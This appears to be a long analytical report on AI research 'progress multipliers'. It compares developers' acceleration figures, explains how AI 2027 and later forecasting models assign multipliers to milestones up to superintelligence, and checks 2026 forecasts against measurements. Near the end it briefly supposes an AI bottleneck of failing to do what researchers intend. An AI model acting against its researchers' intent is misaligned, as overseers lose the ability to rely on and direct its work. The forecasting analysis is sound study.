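A chart of one developer's models can look different from a chart of the whole industry's. In the spring of 2026, outsiders estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's own version it had made about six months of progress in two months. Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores, and that one converted them to Epoch AI's scale so that it could include models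 from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, the results differed because the charts included different models. A developer that is catching up can improve quickly without raising the industry's best score.

Combining companies' figures can also show an acceleration that no single company experienced. Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to account for more of the total.

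### Why the companies' results differ

Anthropic may get more help from AI than Google DeepMind does, but the published figures neither confirm this nor rule it out. AI writes most of the production code at both companies, and their other statistics count different things. Google counts a code change as needing a human if someone steered it, while Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if nobody had to correct the result. Work that someone steered but nobody had to correct could fall into both categories.

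The baselines differ too. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period when, if nostalgebraist is right, the company hadn't yet gained much from reasoning models. If Google DeepMind's baseline starts after its reasoning models arrived, that baseline already includes the earlier speedup. OpenAI's baseline is a period of nearly flat loss. The companies could therefore have the same progress multiplier today and still report very different accelerations.

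Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast at all three. At Google DeepMind, harder problems could cancel most of the gain, leaving a straight line. At Anthropic, 1.3 is within the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got from different analyses of the benchmark scores. At OpenAI, a backlog of research and a larger training run could account for the rest of the fall in loss. So the public data can be explained without large differences in how much AI helps, though METR's private evidence suggests a higher figure for Anthropic.

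Compute probably explains more of the change at Google DeepMind and OpenAI than at Anthropic. Google DeepMind named it as a reason for Argon's above-trend score, and OpenAI seems to have returned to larger pretraining runs. At Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR also had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and including them raised its estimate. Outsiders have a loss figure for one unreleased OpenAI model but can't compare its full abilities with those of earlier models.

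Companies also have reasons to report high or low figures. In a safety report, a finding of rapid self-improvement can create pressure for more safeguards, so a company has some reason to describe its progress as ordinary. In a newspaper interview, the same progress is good publicity. Google DeepMind's two statements fit this pattern, although that doesn't make either of them false. OpenAI published its loss figures while proposing that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measures, and a dramatic chart helps make the case for limits. But Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and that disadvantage to OpenAI is some reason to take the figures seriously.

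## How forecasting models assign multipliers to future milestones

The measurements so far concern AI that helps human researchers. Forecasters also need multipliers for AI that doesn't exist yet, such as a system that could replace those researchers. *AI 2027* used judgement to assign a multiplier to each stage of capability. Later models calculate the multiplier from assumptions about coding, compute and research taste.

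### Four milestones and four multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide progress after the automation of coding into four milestones and estimate how long humans alone, with no extra compute, would take to get from each to the next.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the company's best engineer | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
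| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

The first three milestones also require that the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. "Vastly better" means the AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, a superintelligent researcher's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

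### Where the 5 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. They then list ways to turn cheap code into faster research on the same chips:

- The company can concentrate its compute on the most promising project (1.5 to 3 times as fast). A team that normally gets a fifth of the chips can't use all of them today, because they would sit idle while it wrote code.
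- Researchers can redesign experiments to be smaller (1.2 to 2).
- AI can find bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early (1.2 to 2).
- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5).
- Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which slows research down (0.8 to 1).

Multiplying these ranges gives a central estimate of 5.8, rounded down to 5. All the ranges are guesses, and multiplying them may count the same saving twice, since a smaller experiment also has less waste to remove.

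The formulas from earlier in the report give multipliers below 5. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and becomes 100 times as fast, Kwa's formula and Greenblatt's weights give a multiplier between 1.9 and 3.5, depending on how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. Those formulas leave out any help the AI gives with choosing experiments, so 5 is possible but somewhat optimistic.

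### From 25 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. The first extended the list above and gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this is some reason to distrust the multiplier of 5 as well.

The second method starts with everyone at the company working 30 times as fast, which would leave them a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. An informal poll of six AI safety researchers suggested that having a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because leading companies' work needs more compute, and arrived at a sevenfold speedup. Greenblatt's weights give almost the same figure, 6.5, but using the poll's 60% would have given about 14.

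Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the estimated speedup by 3. Making all of them as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5, based on a survey of eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median respondent thought a company made up of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers. The loss of diversity then roughly halves the total, to 26.

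The third method starts from interviews in which researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be with abundant AI labour. Their average guess was about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it from overall to algorithmic progress, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for better researchers, which gave 24. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But the shared factor of 2.5 came from the same eight people, so an error in it would shift both results in the same direction.

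The figures for superintelligence depend even more on that survey. Respondents put the gap between the best and median researchers at 3.25 times when they considered only research taste. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, which raises the multiplier about tenfold (3.25 squared), to 250. A gap of 2 would give 100, and a gap of 5 would give more than 600. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by a further 8, after allowing for diminishing returns.

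The scenario's multiplier eventually reaches a million, and by the scenario's own account, the definition stops working well at that point. The multiplier is infinite for any discovery humans could never make alone, so a million is a kind of average over research that humans could do slowly and research they couldn't do at all.

### What researchers expected from abundant AI labour

The interviews behind the third method appear in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. They guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

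Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. Small experiments would gain most, because coding makes up much of their cost, but some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, even though it improved GPT-4.

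The five researchers disagreed about how much better experiment design could help. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could matter a lot. Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

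Their answers also show that multiplying separate speedups can overstate the total. When the interviewers asked about each source of efficiency separately, the answers multiplied to about 14 on average, nearly three times the direct answer of 5. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's list for the superhuman coder overstates the speedup by the same factor, the coder's multiplier should be about 2.

METR (2025) ran a pilot forecasting survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If half of progress comes from larger training runs, a threefold overall speedup requires algorithmic progress to be five times as fast, which is *AI 2027*'s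 figure for a superhuman coder. But METR's condition is weaker than *AI 2027*'s milestones because it doesn't require the AI to be 30 times as fast as people. Someone could therefore accept a multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher and still doubt that matching people on a set of tasks would triple the pace of progress.

### Filling in the path between milestones

To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier grows exponentially between milestones. If humans alone would need $Y$ years to get from milestone A to milestone B, then after $y$ of those years' worth of progress the multiplier is

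$$m(y) = m_A\left(\frac{m_B}{m_A}\right)^{y/Y}$$

and the actual time for the whole step is

$$T = \frac{Y}{\ln(m_B/m_A)}\left(\frac{1}{m_A}-\frac{1}{m_B}\right)$$

Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher would take humans alone 19 years, but a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250 reduces this to 0.3 years. The last step goes from 95 years to two months. The human-only times are extremely uncertain (the 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years), and the simulation draws them from wide distributions. But it treats the multipliers as exact, so its range of dates is too narrow even if every other assumption is right.

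The choice of interpolation rule matters most before the first milestone, while the multiplier is still close to 1. Geometric interpolation from 1.1 to 5 gives about 2.3 at the midpoint. If the gain over 1 grows exponentially instead, from 0.1 to 4, the midpoint is only 1.6. Between 5 and 25, the two rules give almost the same midpoint, about 11.

In *Timelines Forecast*, the companion forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) meant to use the second rule, but their code used the first. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 for the superhuman coder, the code gave 3.06 at the midpoint instead of 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median date by about nine months.

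A critic had noticed a problem by running the formula backwards. It implied that AI had made progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3% and 30%. Under the geometric rule, the multiplier falls below 1 far enough in the past, which would mean that AI once slowed research down. Under the intended rule, the multiplier approaches 1 in the past but never drops below it. But the intended rule is still an assumption about the multiplier's path, and nobody has a long enough series of measurements to test it.

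### Davidson's gradual automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* divides the research behind AI software and chips into many tasks rather than assigning multipliers to milestones. It assumes that AI can do more of these tasks as effective compute grows. The main uncertainty is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. The amount of research that gets done depends on the fraction of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. The resulting progress allows AI to automate more tasks.

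If AI does its share of the tasks in almost no time, Amdahl's law gives a researcher uplift of 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. With Greenblatt's weights, the corresponding progress multipliers are 1.13, 1.5 and 3.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do them.

Davidson and the *AI 2027* team also disagreed about the return to research after full automation, meaning how many times AI's abilities double for each doubling of effort. In 2022, Davidson's best guess was 2, which he later lowered to 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures implied about 4.

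The gap comes partly from different ways of measuring improvement. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be a far larger number, or infinite if the old algorithms could never match it. Davidson doubled the return to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that correction was too small. Their measure is closer to what matters for superintelligence, but it is much harder to estimate because nobody trains old designs at enormous scale for comparison.

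### Calculating the multiplier from coding and taste

The AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* models in December 2025. In the new AI Futures Model, the multiplier is an output. The model first combines human and AI programmers into a total amount of coding labour. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, with compute limiting the benefit of extra code. Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. In simplified form, the multiplier is

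$$m = \frac{X_{\text{AI}}}{X_{\text{human}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{human}}}$$

where $X$ is the number of experiments and $T$ is the average value of an experiment, with and without AI. If AI lets a company run 2.5 times as many experiments and makes each worth 1.6 times as much, the multiplier is 4. The resulting progress raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and the model then recalculates the multiplier.

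The milestones are now points that the simulation passes through. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder. The second is still the superhuman AI researcher, which the model defines by the AI's research taste.

With central parameter values, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031 in the new model, about five years later than the January 2027 date in the old one. About two of those years came from AI assistance having a smaller effect before that milestone, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns. Including experiment compute, which the old timelines model left out, added another year. Slower growth in staff and chips added about a year, as did new parameter estimates.

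Progress after full automation also became less explosive in the typical run. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new one, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. Doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations. This brought the group closer to Davidson's view of diminishing returns, although its model reaches that result differently.

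Calculating the multiplier still requires judgement, because someone has to estimate how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much better the best researchers are than the median. But an experiment could in principle measure both, whereas no experiment today could directly test a multiplier of 250.

### Coding uplift as a starting point

The December model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding, but nobody knows what horizon automation would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore adds coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives, and gives uplift the most weight.

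The simplest version assumes that the gain over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is $U_0$ today, the gain doubles every $d$ months and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $U_{AC}$, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. These estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

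The doubling time is hard to estimate. The multiplier reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 for Sonnet 4.5 to 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies that the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. They argue that it doesn't matter much if staff overestimate their uplift, as long as the bias hasn't grown.

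That argument is weaker than it looks because the first figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift for Sonnet 4.5 was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain doubled every 2.7 months. If both surveys were 20% too high, the early uplift was 1.04 and the gain doubled about every five weeks. The surveys also covered different groups, and the first was limited to heavy users of Claude Code.

The August update made two other changes that affect the multiplier. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the assumed gap in research taste between the best and median researchers from 3.7 to 4, after seeing preliminary results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Halstead reports that Claude Opus 5 showed about as much research taste as human experts in that evaluation, on tasks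 with checkable answers. The evaluation is the first direct measurement of taste used in the model, though taste may matter most on questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Greenblatt on full automation

Greenblatt argues that full automation would greatly speed up progress even if diminishing returns prevented it from accelerating indefinitely. One reason is that better software would then produce more research labour. With $\alpha$ as labour's weight in research and $r$ as the return to research effort, a simple growth model gives the pace of software progress after full automation, relative to the pace before, as

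$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha r}$$

This estimate assumes that labour and compute used to grow at the same rate. It also assumes that each doubling of compute now quadruples AI labour, because the company can run twice as many copies and train a more capable model. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55 and Davidson's return of 1.2, software progress becomes about 4.6 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all progress, the overall pace becomes 2.8 times as fast.

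These figures measure observed acceleration, so they can be far lower than a multiplier of 25. In one run of the AI Futures Model that Greenblatt examined, the multiplier rose from 24 to 270 in the year after full automation, but AI advanced only as much that year as it would have in a little over two years at the normal pace. By then, research had become so hard that humans alone would have made almost no progress.

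Greenblatt suspects that the AI Futures Model somewhat underestimates such speedups, because outside coding it barely accounts for the advantages of AI's speed and numbers. But earlier AI systems will already have made many of the easy improvements, so he lowers his estimate of the initial jump and arrives at about 2.5 years of progress in the first year. Growth in compute may also have slowed by then, in which case the speedup would start from a lower rate of progress.

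Some people expect no speedup from the first full automation of AI research. They think language models learn deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, so thinking quickly doesn't let them do original research quickly. Greenblatt replied that such systems would have automated perhaps 98% of AI research, not all of it, so the disagreement is partly about what "full automation" means. *AI 2027* avoids this disagreement by requiring a superhuman researcher to finish tasks 30 times as fast as people, but this only moves the uncertainty from the multiplier to the date when such a researcher arrives.

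### Intuition and the weakest skill

The multipliers in *AI 2027* depend on the views of the modellers and of small groups of five, six and eight researchers, some of them friends. Critics of the timelines forecast objected that a model with so many adjustable parameters can reproduce whatever its creators already believe. Lifland replied that he had tried not to choose parameters to fit his existing beliefs, but probably had to some extent. He and Kokotajlo argued that an explicit model lets others find mistakes, and they paid $500 to the critic who found several. They later added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Letting others find mistakes is a good reason to publish the model, but a multiplier of 25 is still only an informed guess.

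Another problem is that an AI's weakest skill determines when it reaches a milestone. An AI could be far better than people at nine-tenths of AI research and still not count as a superhuman researcher. Two systems at the same milestone could also have quite different multipliers. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require that.

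Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a great strength can make up for a weakness. If AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress would be three times as fast even if AI didn't help carry them out. This answers the simplest argument from Amdahl's law, but only if taste, the ability to choose good experiments, is one of AI's strengths, and so far AI has helped more with coding. The AI Futures Model handles this better by tracking coding and taste separately, though it may still miss other weaknesses. Halstead suggests that the next bottleneck could be poor judgement about evidence or a failure to do what researchers intend. In that case, coding uplift would stop growing at its present rate.

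### Forecasts for 2026

By late 2026, people could compare the first part of these forecasts with measurements.

| Estimate | Period | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | End of 2026 | 1.9 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic (April 2025) | When AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks | 1.05 to 1.6, relative to 2024 |
| Lifland and colleagues (August 2026) | August 2026 | About 1.2, converted from Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 |
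| METR's central estimates for Anthropic | October 2026 | About 1.9, converted from overall progress |

A trend line for the second row suggested that AI would master RE-Bench in 2026. The third row uses the assumptions of the imaginary laboratory, where coding takes half of researchers' time.

At first, the scenario's figure seemed too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures of AI were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that AI's help to research was further behind. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated the multiplier for early 2025 because METR's trial, which found a slowdown, hadn't yet come out. It now estimated that the multiplier had grown by late 2025 to about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

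The modellers then moved their dates earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic implies a multiplier almost identical to the one *AI 2027* gave for 2026. This is a limited success for the scenario, because METR's estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Even if the 2026 figure is correct, it is little evidence about the multipliers for later milestones, which *AI 2027* derived in a different way.

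The August estimate of coding uplift is harder to reconcile with METR's result. A multiplier of 1.9 requires a researcher uplift of about 3.3. If AI helped only with coding, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, the coding uplift would have to be about 11, even if extra code easily made up for a shortage of other work. So either Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was much too low, METR's estimate is too high, or AI already helps a lot with work other than coding. The first would change the forecast the most. With an uplift of 11 in October 2026 and the same five-month doubling time, the formula puts the Automated Coder in March 2027, over a year earlier than Kokotajlo's August inputs do.
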